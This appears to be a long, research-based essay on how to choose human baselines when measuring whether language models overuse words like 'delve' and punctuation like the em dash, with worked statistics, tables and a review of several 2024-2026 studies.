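Matching makes it simple to guard against the "Deborah" problem, because every model text has a human partner. A sign test ignores repetition within a text and counts only the pairs in which one text contains the word and the other doesn't. If the model and the human authors were equally likely to use the word, the model's text would contain it in about half of those pairs. Suppose the model's text has the word in 12 of 14 such pairs. The probability of a split at least that uneven is 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) ÷ 2¹⁴, or about 0.013. The paired texts should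 be about equally long, since a longer text has more chances to contain any given word.

A baseline can also come from a single publication. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) compared *New York Times*-style text from six models with real *Times* writing and found systematic differences in grammar. Using one newspaper removes differences between newspapers, but the result applies only to that newspaper's style.

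### What matching leaves in

A 500-word human opening makes the model write more like the human author, and few people who use an assistant provide one. Someone who simply asks for a short story may get "tapestry" more often than these studies measured. The size of this effect is uncertain, but instructions can change a model's style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* had GPT-3.5 continue texts with either a one-line instruction or the long system prompt that ChatGPT reportedly used in 2023. With the long prompt, GPT-3.5's style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the one-line instruction. A measured rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt.

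The same study found that human texts change as they go along. In English, the second parts were on average more informational and less conversational than the first parts. It is therefore better to compare a model's continuation with the human continuation than with the whole human text, where the difference between beginnings and later passages would be another confound.

Memorization is a problem for any human text that was public before the model's training. If a model has seen the real second half and reproduces it, its word rates will match the author's exactly, and its tics will disappear from the measurement. The benchmark's creators could not rule out that their British corpus was in the training data, but they inspected the continuations and found none that reproduced the original exactly. A model could still reproduce some phrases from memory, which would pull the ratio toward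 1. Texts written after the model's training would be safer, but their authors may have used a model.

Human texts written for the same task as the model's may still come from poorly matched writers. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) criticize an earlier comparison that used 126 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, without detailed information about who wrote them. Another used five sample essays by professional teachers without information about their linguistic backgrounds. In both cases, the model's writing might differ from the essays because it comes from a model or because it is in a different variety of English.

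Many chat answers have no close human counterpart. People rarely write four organized paragraphs to a stranger within seconds of the question. A researcher could use forum replies, encyclopedia entries or emails from a knowledgeable colleague, but these are different genres and would give different ratios. The example answers that annotators write for post-training are probably the nearest match, but Juzek and Ward point out that many datasets of human feedback are not public. Even if they were, comparing a model with the answers it learned to imitate would show how well it had learned, not whether those answers resemble what other people write.

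### The case for a corpus-wide baseline

A corpus-wide baseline is a large, general collection of human text that isn't matched to the prompt. It is convenient because the same word list works for every model and every request. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of tools for finding and suppressing tics, has a model answer 2,000 creative-writing prompts from Reddit, then divides each word's frequency in the answers by its frequency in human text. For single words, it uses a corpus-wide baseline from wordfreq, a software library that combines sources such as Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books and social media. For sequences of two or three words, it uses a narrower baseline of creative writing from Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg.

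With gemma-3-12b, a Google model, the name "Elara" scored 85,513, "shimmered" 2,882 and "stammered" 2,043. The sequence "heart hammered ribs" (Antislop drops common words such as "against") scored 1,192. The score for "stammered" comes from comparing stories with general text, while the score for "heart hammered ribs" comes from comparing stories mostly with other stories, so the two shouldn't be ranked together.

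"Stammered" is more common in stories than in encyclopedias, so genre must account for some of gemma-3-12b's ratio of 2,043. If creative writing makes up a share s of a general corpus, a word's rate in the corpus is at least s times its rate in creative writing. A model that used the word exactly as often as human storytellers could therefore have a ratio of at most 1 ÷ s. If s is 1%, genre alone can produce a ratio of up to 100, and gemma-3-12b would still use "stammered" at least 20 times as often as human storytellers. Genre could easily account for all of a ratio of 15, but it could account for all of the 2,043 only if creative writing made up less than 0.05% of the corpus. This limit is exact for a corpus that simply pools its texts, but it is only a guide for Antislop because wordfreq combines its sources differently.

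The best argument for a huge corpus is that it takes one to measure how often people use rare words. Even if every hundredth word of gemma-3-12b's stories were "Elara", a model-to-human ratio of 85,513 would mean that people use the name about once in 8.6 million words. The human half of Reinhart and colleagues' main comparison has 4.1 million words, and the 10,000 original abstracts in Juzek and Ward's first study have about 2 million. At PubMed's overall rate for "delves", there is a better than even chance that those abstracts don't contain the word.

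A matched baseline may be large enough to establish overuse even when it is too small to measure how great the overuse is. If the 10,000 abstracts contained no "delves", the upper limit on the human rate would be 1.9 per million words, and GPT-3.5's rate of 183 per million would be at least 97 times as high. A corpus can also be both large and fairly well matched. PubMed as a whole has over five billion words, all in the right genre, and lacks only the one-to-one match of topics. Needing more human text therefore doesn't justify mixing in other genres.

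The other argument for a general baseline is that readers see model text alongside everything else they read. But a general baseline can indicate overuse even when readers see a word no more often than before. Suppose someone reads 900,000 words of forum comments a year, in which people use "moreover" 10 times per million words, and 100,000 words of medical abstracts, in which they use it 100 times per million. That reader sees the word 9 + 10 = 19 times. If a model takes over writing the abstracts and uses "moreover" as often as medical authors do, the reader still sees it 19 times, yet the model's rate is more than 5 times the rate across all the human text the person used to read.

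Now suppose the reader starts asking an assistant instead of the forum, so that 100,000 words of answers replace 100,000 words of comments. If the assistant writes like a medical abstract, the reader sees "moreover" 8 + 10 + 10 = 28 times, almost 50% more than before. For this reader, the model's text should be compared with the forum comments it replaced. A general average is most defensible when the model's text replaces nothing, as with an answer that nobody would otherwise have written. The average should then reflect what the reader reads, and few people read Wikipedia, subtitles and news in the proportions used in a word list.

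The choice of baseline affects which words a model avoids when a tool acts on the list. Antislop can make a model avoid up to 8,000 words and phrases, either while it writes or through further training. A word that is rare in the baseline may be ordinary in some community's English, and Paech and colleagues list the suppression of "legitimate dialects, or minority styles" among the possible harms. They recommend that a person review any list before using it in a product, and they provide a whitelist for words the tool should leave alone.

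### When the model chooses the genre

Matching human text to the form of a model's answer can hide the model's tendency to answer every request in the same genre. Suppose someone asks how to get coffee out of a shirt, and the model produces a short essay with an introduction and a conclusion. A researcher who compares it with household-advice articles may find that both use "additionally" about equally often. That comparison is accurate, but the person hadn't asked for an article, and a human reply would probably have been two sentences long. The researcher should match the human text to the request instead, so that the difference in "additionally" shows up.

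There is some evidence that models "write a certain way" and don't necessarily adapt as people do, as Reinhart says in Carnegie Mellon University's *A new study identifies differences between human and AI-generated text*. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays by people with essays by models. The models' essays had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives, a shift from personal experience toward impersonal argument. Even when asked to make minimal edits to an existing essay, models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, while people who revised essays typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%. The baseline for these edits was the writer's own draft, so the genre was already fixed. If the researchers had compared the edited essays with academic prose, the shortage of pronouns might have looked normal.

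The habit is not absolute. In the *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, the chat version of GPT-3.5 wrote press and academic texts much as its text-completion version did, but in fiction it moved even further away from informational prose. With 500 words of a novel in the prompt, it seems to have exaggerated the genre instead of ignoring it. A continuation study is a weak test of the habit because the human opening already sets the genre. Finding out which genre a model defaults to requires an ordinary request that leaves the genre open.

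Rudnicka and Juzek did roughly that with six more recent models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini-3 Flash. They reused prompts from a 2024 study on climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation. The models' use of contractions ranged from just over 1,200 to more than 30,000 per million words. Against any human baseline between those two rates, one of the models overuses contractions and another underuses them, so it makes little sense to ask whether "AI" overuses them without naming the model.

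Asking a model to imitate a particular person's style does not remove these differences. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six models write reviews in the style of individual human reviewers. When the researchers plotted the reviews by similarity, each model's reviews formed a distinct cluster. Such plots can exaggerate the separation between groups, but the result suggests that each model would still show its own tics when compared with a baseline matched to a single author.

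Matched comparisons also go out of date quickly. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, suggests that "delve" and similar words became rarer there after 2024 because newer models produced them less often. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) had current models write abstracts of the same length as real ones. Claude Sonnet 5 used the Korean equivalents of "contribute", "emphasize" and other words that a 2024 model favored at only 6% to 20% of their rate in real abstracts from 2026. Given the same task and length, Claude overused the plainer verb *salpyeoboda* ("look into"), while OpenAI's model underused it. The verb appeared in 18% of Claude's abstracts and 4% of the OpenAI model's, compared with 11% of the real ones.

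## Em dashes in edited and casual writing

Some published essays contain an em dash about every 60 words, and others about every 3,000. Freeburg, an independent researcher, compared eight such essays with text from twelve models in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026). Freeburg gave each model the prompt "Write a 1000-word essay about [topic]" for ten everyday topics, which produced about 10,000 words per model, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote on only three topics because of usage limits. Freeburg then repeated the prompts with an instruction to write flowing prose without markdown, the plain-text codes that produce headings, bullet points and bold type. The two sets of model essays total about 240,000 words, all from February and March 2026.

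The human essays total 57,232 words of literary criticism, journalism and technical writing. Their em dash rates per thousand words have a weighted mean of 3.23 (longer essays count for more), a median of 3.83 and a range of 0.33 to 17.12. The table gives the rates of seven of the models with the ordinary prompt, and their overuse ratios against three of the human figures.

| Model | Em dashes per thousand words | Ratio to lowest essay | Ratio to mean | Ratio to highest essay |
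|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 32 | 3.3 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 28 | 2.8 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 21 | 2.2 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 12 | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 4.3 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Not every model overuses em dashes. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the two Llama models used fewer than the human mean. The Llama models used none in about 40,000 words, and Freeburg checked that they had not written double hyphens or en dashes instead. A count of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.69 ÷ 40, or about 0.09 per thousand words, which is still below the rate in the lowest essay. No other model fell outside the human range.

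GPT-4.1 uses em dashes at three times the human mean. That rate is within the human range, but the mean is a fairer standard for someone who reads its answers all day.

The prompt also affects how often a model uses em dashes. When Freeburg told the models to avoid markdown, without mentioning em dashes, Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 9.09 to 0.19 per thousand words, so its ratio to the human mean fell from 2.8 to 0.06. GPT-4.1's rate barely changed, at 9.10. When Freeburg added "Do not use em dashes", Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 produced none, but GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 per thousand words, above the human mean.

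Keleher's small test in *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from* includes two models newer than any of Freeburg's. GPT-5.5 used dashes at about 40% of GPT-4.1's rate, and Claude Opus 4.7 at about two thirds of it. If GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per thousand words in this test too, GPT-5.5 would have used about 4 and Claude Opus 4.7 about 7. These are rough guesses, since Keleher calls the analysis superficial, the two models produced only 26 and 50 dashes, and the first prompt in Keleher's *Em dash investigation code* asks for a short LinkedIn post instead of an essay.

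### What eight essays can support

Freeburg's human authors chose their own subjects instead of answering the models' prompts, and they wrote about 7,150 words each on average, seven times what the models were asked for. Length seems to affect the em dash rate. When Freeburg asked for 5,000 words on three topics, GPT-4.1's rate rose to 14.03, which is 4.3 times the human mean, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose to 12.91. Genre could change the ratio in either direction, since nobody knows how many em dashes these eight authors would use in a short essay on an everyday topic.

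The mean is also sensitive to individual essays. A rate of 3.23 per 1,000 words over 57,232 words comes to about 185 em dashes. Adding a ninth essay of average length with the same rate as the highest one would raise the mean to 4.8 and lower GPT-4.1's ratio from 3.3 to 2.2. If the ninth essay matched the lowest rate instead, the ratio would rise to 3.7.

Even with the same essays, the mean depends on how they are weighted. If every essay counts equally, the highest essay and the median of 3.83 imply a mean of at least 4.2, so GPT-4.1's ratio is at most about 2.5. The longer essays must therefore have had lower dash rates, on the whole, than the shorter ones. Both weightings are valid. Weighting by length gives the rate in the text as a whole, and equal weighting gives the rate in a typical author's essay.

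Eight essays are too few to represent edited prose. If Freeburg had drawn them at random from all edited essays, and exactly one used more em dashes than GPT-4.1, a 95% interval for the share of edited essays that exceed GPT-4.1 would run from 0.3% to 53%. GPT-4.1 might use more em dashes than nearly every professional essayist, or about as many as the average one. The essays were not a random sample, so the uncertainty is even greater than that interval suggests.

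Freeburg writes that claims of overuse need qualifying by genre and author, but this qualification tends to be omitted. McGill Office for Science and Society's *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?* tells readers that they are "not imagining this em-dash overuse" and cites a frequency 3.28 times higher for GPT-4.1. It doesn't give the range of the human essays, one of which used more em dashes than GPT-4.1, or mention that some models used fewer than the human mean. It also reports that em dashes were almost entirely resistant to instructions. That is roughly right for GPT-4.1, but not for Claude Opus 4.6, which cut them by 98% without being asked to.

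Human writers' em dash rates vary so widely that a high rate is weak evidence of who wrote a particular text. Miranda (2026), in *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint*, argues that a suspicious reader should compare the text with the author's earlier writing. The author's earlier writing is a sensible baseline for judging one person's text, but it can't show whether a model overuses em dashes in general.

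### Em dash rates by genre

Nineteenth-century novels have plenty of em dashes. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, *Oliver Twist* has 4.5 per thousand words, *Moby-Dick* 7.8 and *Jane Eyre* 11.1. GPT-4.1's essays use them at about the same rate as *Jane Eyre*. Writers of the period also used dashes to blank out names and places, so not all of the dashes in these novels mark a break in a sentence.

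Text on the web has far fewer em dashes. *AI-Generated Substacks?* (Brewster, 2026) found about one per thousand words in top essays on the newsletter platform Substack before ChatGPT's release. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found 0.58 per thousand words in a sample of English-language web pages of all kinds from early 2023. It counted only pages published after ChatGPT's release, so a few probably contained model text already. The McGill article found 1.62 per thousand words in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that imitates an early model's training data.

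Part of the gap between those last two figures may come from which pages each collection includes. The web archive that Bestvater and colleagues used probably underrepresents sites with paywalls, as Pew Research Center acknowledges in its account of the method. Many newspapers and magazines have paywalls and employ copy editors. So even a huge sample of the web may contain too little of the writing in which em dashes are most common.

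*The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026) reports that 2021 press releases by members of the US Congress had about 0.10 em dashes without spaces around them and 0.04 with spaces per thousand characters. Combined, that is roughly 0.8 per thousand words, at about six characters per word, including the space after it.

| Human text | Em dashes per thousand words | GPT-4.1's ratio |
|---|---|---|
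| *Jane Eyre* | 11.1 | 0.96 |
| *Moby-Dick* | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| *Oliver Twist* | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Freeburg's eight essays | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| OpenWebText | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Substack essays before ChatGPT | about 1 | about 11 |
| Congressional press releases, 2021 | about 0.8 | about 13 |
| Web pages, early 2023 | 0.58 | 18 |

Depending on the row, GPT-4.1 uses em dashes either as often as human writers or 18 times as often. A corpus that mixed these genres could give almost any ratio in between, depending on the mix, just as the share of essays determined the ratio for "hence". The rows are only roughly comparable because their counting rules differ.

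The evidence on academic writing is mixed and hard to place in the table. Bestvater and colleagues mention it alongside journalism as writing that uses a lot of em dashes. But Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, found at least one em dash in only 4.23% of the Discussion sections of preprints posted to medRxiv, a server for medical research, before ChatGPT's release. This is a share of documents, so it can't be converted directly into a rate. For comparison, if em dashes were placed at random at GPT-4.1's rate, only about 0.5% of 500-word sections would have none, compared with 96% of the medRxiv sections.

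Medical authors may prefer other marks. Editing Research's *Punctuation changes based on genre* (2023) summarizes a study in which Sun and Wang counted ten kinds of punctuation in speech, fiction, magazines, newspapers and academic writing. Academic writing had the most parentheses and semicolons, either of which can often replace a dash. The study counted hyphens but not dashes, so it does not fill the gap in the table.

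### Why casual writing has fewer em dashes

People who complain about em dashes often compare a model's writing with forum posts and messages. Language Hat's *ChatGPT and the Em Dash* quotes Nitsuh Abebe of the *New York Times*, who describes "a weird consensus" online that humans do not use dashes. Novelists do use them, but it is natural to believe otherwise if most of what you read is unedited.

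One reason is that standard keyboards have no em dash key, so a person needs a shortcut, a menu or an autocorrect rule to type one, as Czuma points out in both studies. A model produces an em dash as easily as a comma.

Many people type two hyphens for an em dash. Word processors often convert them, but comment boxes may not. *The dash for AI* (2025), a Shady Characters post by Keith Houston, who writes about the history of punctuation, gives the social network Bluesky as an example of software that does not convert them. The same person may therefore produce em dashes in a report and none in a forum comment, despite typing the same punctuation in both.

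In published prose, someone usually corrects the dashes, but the dash and spacing they use depend on the country and the publisher. Houston explains that American writers normally mark a break with an em dash and no spaces, while British writers mostly use the shorter en dash with a space on each side. A reader's comment on his post adds that American newspapers put spaces around the em dash. This agrees with the rules Czuma cites, in which Associated Press style for news requires the spaces and the *Chicago Manual of Style* omits them. In congressional press releases, 67% of em dashes had no spaces, 30% had spaces and the rest were mixed.

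A British newspaper could use an en dash in every paragraph and no em dashes. If that newspaper were the baseline, an American novelist who uses em dashes would have an infinite overuse ratio, because the baseline rate would be zero.

Some corpora also change the characters. PubMed was the best-matched baseline for "delves", but it is useless for em dashes. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (Czuma, 2026) compared the abstracts of 4,000 papers from 2024 in a full-text archive with the versions that four databases supply. Among abstracts with typographic punctuation (dashes, curly quotation marks and similar characters), at least one such character survived in 0.6% for PubMed, 34% for OpenAlex, 96% for Semantic Scholar and 98% for Crossref. PubMed replaces dashes with hyphens, which explains why Czuma's first search there found no em dashes.

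A partial loss is more dangerous because it is easier to miss. If only a third of the em dashes in a human corpus remain, a model that uses them as often as the original writers did will have an overuse ratio of 3. That is almost as high as GPT-4.1's ratio when measured against Freeburg's essays. Em dashes that have become hyphens are also hard to restore. Once "it rained—we left" has become "it rained-we left", a program can't easily distinguish that hyphen from the one in a compound like "well-known".

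Many Project Gutenberg files use two hyphens for every dash, so a search for the em dash character could find almost none in a novel full of dashes. The fiction in Reinhart and colleagues' six-genre corpus came from Project Gutenberg.

### A rule for counting dashes

The reader who commented on Houston's post argues that the em dash is not really a punctuation mark. The mark is the dash, and em dashes, spaced en dashes and double hyphens are ways of printing it. This distinction is useful for counting. A researcher who wants to know whether a model interrupts its sentences more often than people do should count every form of the dash:

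| Form | Example | Count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Em dash, with or without spaces | it rained—we left | Yes |
| En dash with spaces | it rained – we left | Yes |
| Two hyphens between words | it rained--we left | Yes |
| Single hyphen with spaces | it rained - we left | Yes |
| Hyphen in a compound | well-known | No |
| Range of numbers, with any dash | 1934—1971 | No |
| Pair of names, with any dash | Biden—Harris | No |
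| Dateline | BOSTON, MA — | No |

Before counting, the researcher should compare a few documents with their originals to make sure the dashes were preserved, and remove headings, list markers and datelines. A single dateline in a 400-word press release adds 2.5 em dashes per thousand words, about three times the rate in the rest of the text. Czuma's program removed a dateline only if it contained a US state or territory, to avoid deleting the start of a real sentence. About 5% of releases still had an em dash near the beginning, which was more than the limit Czuma had set in advance. When Czuma left out the first 120 characters of every release as a check, the main result hardly changed.

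The same counting rule should apply to the model's text and the human text. An aside set off by em dashes in the middle of a sentence counts as two, because it has a dash at each end.

Suppose 10,000 words of British email contain 2 em dashes, 18 spaced en dashes and 10 spaced or double hyphens. A model writes 10,000 words of similar email with 30 em dashes. Counting only em dashes gives an overuse ratio of 15. Counting every dash gives a ratio of 1, because the model and the British writers interrupt their sentences equally often. Both ratios are worth reporting because many readers notice the em dash itself, but the model differs from the British writers only in typography.

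Models also differ in which dashes they use and how they space them. In Keleher's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 62 em dashes with spaces and none without, while GPT-5 wrote 2 with spaces and 87 without. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 17 spaced en dashes and no em dashes. Czuma's main measure for press releases counts only em dashes without spaces, so it would miss all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Freeburg counted em dashes with or without spaces but not en dashes, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of 1.28 may be too low. Likewise, if any of the eight human essays followed the British convention of using spaced en dashes, its author may have used far more dashes than were counted.

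The rule will miscount some hyphens, such as double hyphens in computer commands and spaced hyphens in ranges like "3 - 5", so it is worth checking a few hundred matches by hand. Czuma did this for 200 preprints and the program was right about all of them, but it only had to find em dashes. The fuller rule requires more judgment and would probably do somewhat worse.

### Do models copy edited prose or exceed it?

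Houston thinks that models use em dashes because they were trained on edited books. Many of their training texts date from a time when anything published first went through an editor, a copyeditor, a proofreader and a typesetter. On this view, models' punctuation resembles that of professional writing, and their em dashes seem excessive only when compared with unedited text.

Wikipedia's guide "Signs of AI writing" says that models use em dashes "more often than nonprofessional human-written text of the same genre", as quoted by FlowingData. This is sometimes taken to support the opposing view, that models use more em dashes than even professional writers in the same genre. But the guide compares models only with nonprofessionals, which makes sense for an encyclopedia that volunteers write. A model that wrote exactly like a professional encyclopedist would also use more em dashes than the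 volunteers. The guide attributes the models' em dashes to novels in the training data, which is close to Houston's explanation.

The guide also says that models use em dashes where people would more likely use commas, colons or parentheses, and that they often do so in a formulaic way, for emphasis. Counting em dashes cannot test this, because a model and a novelist could use them at the same rate even if the model used every one to introduce the same kind of dramatic afterthought.

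There is decent evidence that some models use em dashes more often than professional writers do in some genres. Before ChatGPT, press releases by congressional staff and popular newsletters, many of them by professional authors, had around one em dash per thousand words or fewer. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 used nine or more in Freeburg's essays. The difference in genre could explain some of that gap, but it could explain all of it only if the models used about 90% fewer em dashes in newsletters than in essays. Em dashes have also become more common in preprints and press releases since ChatGPT's release. If assistants caused that rise, it suggests that they use em dashes more often than the authors they replaced, since equal use would not have changed the rate.

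The case that language models overuse em dashes is much weaker when the baseline is literary essays or fiction. GPT-4.1's em dash rate is within the range of Freeburg's essays and slightly below that of *Jane Eyre*, though a Victorian novel is a poor baseline for a modern essay.

Edited prose also does not easily explain why models differ so much. If models copied their training text, those trained on similar text should have similar rates, but Freeburg found rates from 0 to 10.62. OpenAI's rate fell by 87% between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. A change in the training data, which OpenAI does not publish, could be responsible, but Freeburg attributes the differences between models to post-training, which is more plausible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that the company adjusted how often ChatGPT uses em dashes because of what users liked.

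Freeburg could test this on only one model family. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote 4 em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per thousand, and the assistant wrote none in 9,241. If both had the same underlying rate, all four would appear in the base model's text about 5% of the time. Including the assistant's roughly 10,000 words from the main experiment, which also had none, lowers this to below 1%. Post-training probably reduced the rate, unless all four came from one unusual essay. The base model's rate is more of a problem for Houston's explanation. Its 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 1.25 per thousand words, so the base model used em dashes less often than OpenWebText, let alone published essays. It did not learn to use them as often as edited books do, though one small model can't settle whether Houston's explanation is right.

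According to Freeburg's summary of *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke attributes the em dashes to the many digitized books in the training data from the nineteenth century, when the em dash was most popular. Goedecke rejects the simpler explanation that ordinary English is full of em dashes and models just reproduce them. The rates for Dickens, Melville and Brontë make the nineteenth-century explanation plausible, but it does not account for why Llama avoids em dashes.

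Freeburg's own theory is that models' heavy use of em dashes comes from markdown. Models learn from huge amounts of text in which dashes separate sections and introduce list items, and when an instruction forbids headings and bullets, they can still use em dashes to divide up the text. Freeburg raises the obvious objection that the em dash has no function in markdown. The theory is also compatible with any rate of em dashes, since post-training could have amplified the habit in a model that uses many and suppressed it in a model that uses few. Freeburg admits that this makes the theory hard to test, and suggests looking at a model trained on very little markdown. If such a model used just as many em dashes before post-training, that would be evidence against the theory.

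Deciding whether a model uses em dashes more often than edited prose does requires a better baseline than anyone has yet used. A researcher could take several hundred magazine essays from before ChatGPT, have a model write an essay for the same publication on each topic and at the same length, and count every form of the dash in both sets. Both sets would have the same house style if the model followed it. Counting the dashes in the authors' unedited drafts as well would show how many the editors had added.

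## How common "delve" is in Nigerian and other Englishes

Em dash rates depend mostly on genre and typography, but the argument over "delve" has mostly been about varieties of English. It began in April 2024, when Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup funder Y Combinator, noticed the word in a stranger's email proposing a project. He wrote on X that this was "a sign that text was written by ChatGPT". Many Nigerians replied that "delve" is an ordinary word.

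TheCable (2024), a Nigerian news site, collected many of the replies. One person called "delve" "normal regular parlance in Nigeria and many places". Another remembered school principals who used words like "perambulate" and "lackadaisical" every week. A third suggested that people from countries where English isn't the spoken language use a lot of "written-first" words because they learned English from writing. TechCabal's *Delve into AI* (2025), which announced a column of that name on AI in Africa, also describes Nigerians and other Africans who learned English through literature. Flaming Hydra's *Delving Into Reader's Digest* is by an essayist who learned to speak English as a second language but was "a first language reader".

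These replies show that people use the word, but not that Nigerians use it more often than Americans do. Hardly anyone keeps track of how often they hear an ordinary word.

Graham's critics also answered a stronger claim than the one he made in the posts they quoted. TheCable and Pulse Nigeria's *Nigerians blast American influencer for claiming ‘delve’ is only used by ChatGPT* both report him as saying that only ChatGPT uses "delve". A sign can have exceptions and still be right more often than not, so Graham's claim is weakened only if the people who might have sent him that email write "delve" fairly often.

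Pulse Nigeria quotes a user who said that "delve" is common in everyday speech, especially when people address a formal gathering. Graham replied that this was exactly the problem, because formal language in essays and emails "just gets in the way". His reply is advice about writing, so counting how often people use the word can't confirm or refute it.

On 16 April, Alex Hern proposed in his *Guardian* column that "delve" is ordinary in Nigerian business English and that annotators in Africa had taught it to ChatGPT. Willison (2024), in *18th April 2024*, a post on a programmer's blog, called this "a pretty solid theory". The evidence for the word's frequency seems to have been thin. In a comment under Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?*, the linguist Mark Liberman says the column cites an earlier claim that the word is common in Nigerian English, but neither he nor Willison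 mentions a count.

The claim spread anyway. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) retells the dispute and explains that a heightened register is more ordinary in Nigerian English. It says that for some people this became the accepted explanation for the models' "delve". Whether Nigerians use the word more than other people is a separate question from whether annotators passed it on, and can be tested without a model.

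### A search of the International Corpus of English

The International Corpus of English (ICE) is the obvious place to compare how common "delve" is in different Englishes. It began in 1990 to help linguists compare national varieties, and its teams follow a common design. A standard component has a million words of speech and writing from after 1989.

Juzek and Ward searched ICE for their 21 words, which include "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving". They found no evidence that the words were especially common in any variety, and concluded that their "initial analysis" does not support Hern's hypothesis.

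This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it sounds, because ICE is small and its Nigerian part is smaller than most, with about 400,000 words of writing. Suppose that Nigerians use "delve" 6.2 times per million words, about four times the American rate of 1.6. We would then expect 2.5 occurrences in the Nigerian texts, with a 29% chance of finding one or none. A single occurrence is a rate of 2.5 per million, which would hardly stand out in a chart.

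Juzek and Ward also charted each form of "delve" separately, which splits an already tiny count. They were looking for a pattern across 21 words, but Hern's claim about frequency could be true of "delve" even if Nigerians used "surpassing" and "groundbreaking" no more than anyone else.

### Five word pairs in Nigerian English

Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, counted "delve" in Nigerian and US English as part of a test on Meta's Llama models. The Nigerian text was the written part of ICE, and the US text was a sample of the Corpus of Contemporary American English that excluded speech and television. Chooi counted pairs of neighboring words, so the figures are for pairs that contain "delve".

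| Human text | Pairs with "delve" | All pairs | Per million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written Nigerian English | 5 | 400,782 | 12.5 |
| US English | 22 | 7,004,385 | 3.1 |

The Nigerian rate is 12.5 ÷ 3.1, or about 4 times the US rate. When both counts are small, a common approximation for the 95% interval of the ratio is:

limits = ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

Here a and b are the two counts. With counts of 5 and 22, the square root is 0.495 and the interval runs from 1.5 to 10.5. By this calculation, Nigerians use the word more often, though perhaps only 1.5 times as often.

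But the formula assumes that the counted events are independent, and the pairs are not. The phrase "to delve into" contains two of them, "to delve" and "delve into". If every "delve" produced two pairs, the true counts would be half as large, 2.5 and 11. With those counts, the ratio stays at 4 but the interval widens to about 1 to 16, so the data barely exclude a ratio of 1, if at all.

The doubling can't be exact, because three of Chooi's six "delve" counts (two for the human corpora and four for Llama models) are odd. Some occurrences must have produced only one pair, perhaps because a text started or stopped there. Five pairs could therefore come from three to five occurrences.

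So few occurrences are weak evidence of a difference between the two countries. The Nigerian corpus has 5.4% of the combined text. If both countries used "delve" equally often, the chance of at least 3 of 14 occurrences being Nigerian would be 3.7%, and the chance of at least 5 of 27 would be 1.4%. These one-sided probabilities assume that each occurrence is independent, but one Nigerian writer who was fond of the word could have supplied all the Nigerian ones.

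Chooi searched for the letters "delve", which finds "delves" and "delved" but misses "delving". This omission affects both countries, so it probably matters less than the sample size. Chooi describes the fourfold difference as directional and leaves the origin of the models' "delve" to future work.

### Why the two results can coexist

Chooi's Nigerian text comes from the same corpus that Juzek and Ward searched. The two studies reached different results largely because they compared Nigerian English with different things.

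Juzek and Ward asked whether any variety stood out from the others, while Chooi compared Nigerian English with US English. Both results would be correct if "delve" were fairly common in Nigeria, India, Kenya and the Philippines but rare in the United States. Nigeria would then have a higher rate than the US without standing out from the other countries where the word is common.

Chance alone could also explain why the two findings differ. Suppose the Nigerian part of ICE has 3 occurrences in 400,000 words and the British part has 2 in a million. The ratio is 3.75, nearly the same as Chooi's, but its interval runs from about 0.6 to 22, so a researcher could reasonably report no evidence of a difference. Chooi's US sample is seven times as large as a full ICE component, which makes the US rate more reliable but not the Nigerian one.

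The larger US sample also includes other genres. Both corpora contain several kinds of writing, but in different proportions, which Chooi names as a key limitation. Some of the fourfold difference could be a difference between genres, such as essays and fiction. Juzek and Ward's combined rates for "delve", "delves" and "delved", the forms Chooi's search would find, give an idea of how much genre matters.

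| Text | "Delve", "delves" and "delved" per million words |
|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts | 1.5 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1 |
| News-heavy corpus | 3.6 |
| arXiv abstracts | 7.6 |
| US English (Chooi) | 1.6 to 3.1 |
| Written Nigerian English (Chooi) | 6.2 to 12.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini's medical abstracts | 42 |
| GPT-3.5's medical abstracts | 209 |

The ranges for Chooi's corpora depend on whether each "delve" produced two pairs or one. ArXiv authors use the word about five times as often as PubMed authors, a bigger gap than the one between Nigeria and the US. Some of that gap may come from ChatGPT, since both collections run into 2024. Still, the comparison makes it plausible that a different mix of genres alone could make the word two or three times as common in one country's corpus as in another's.

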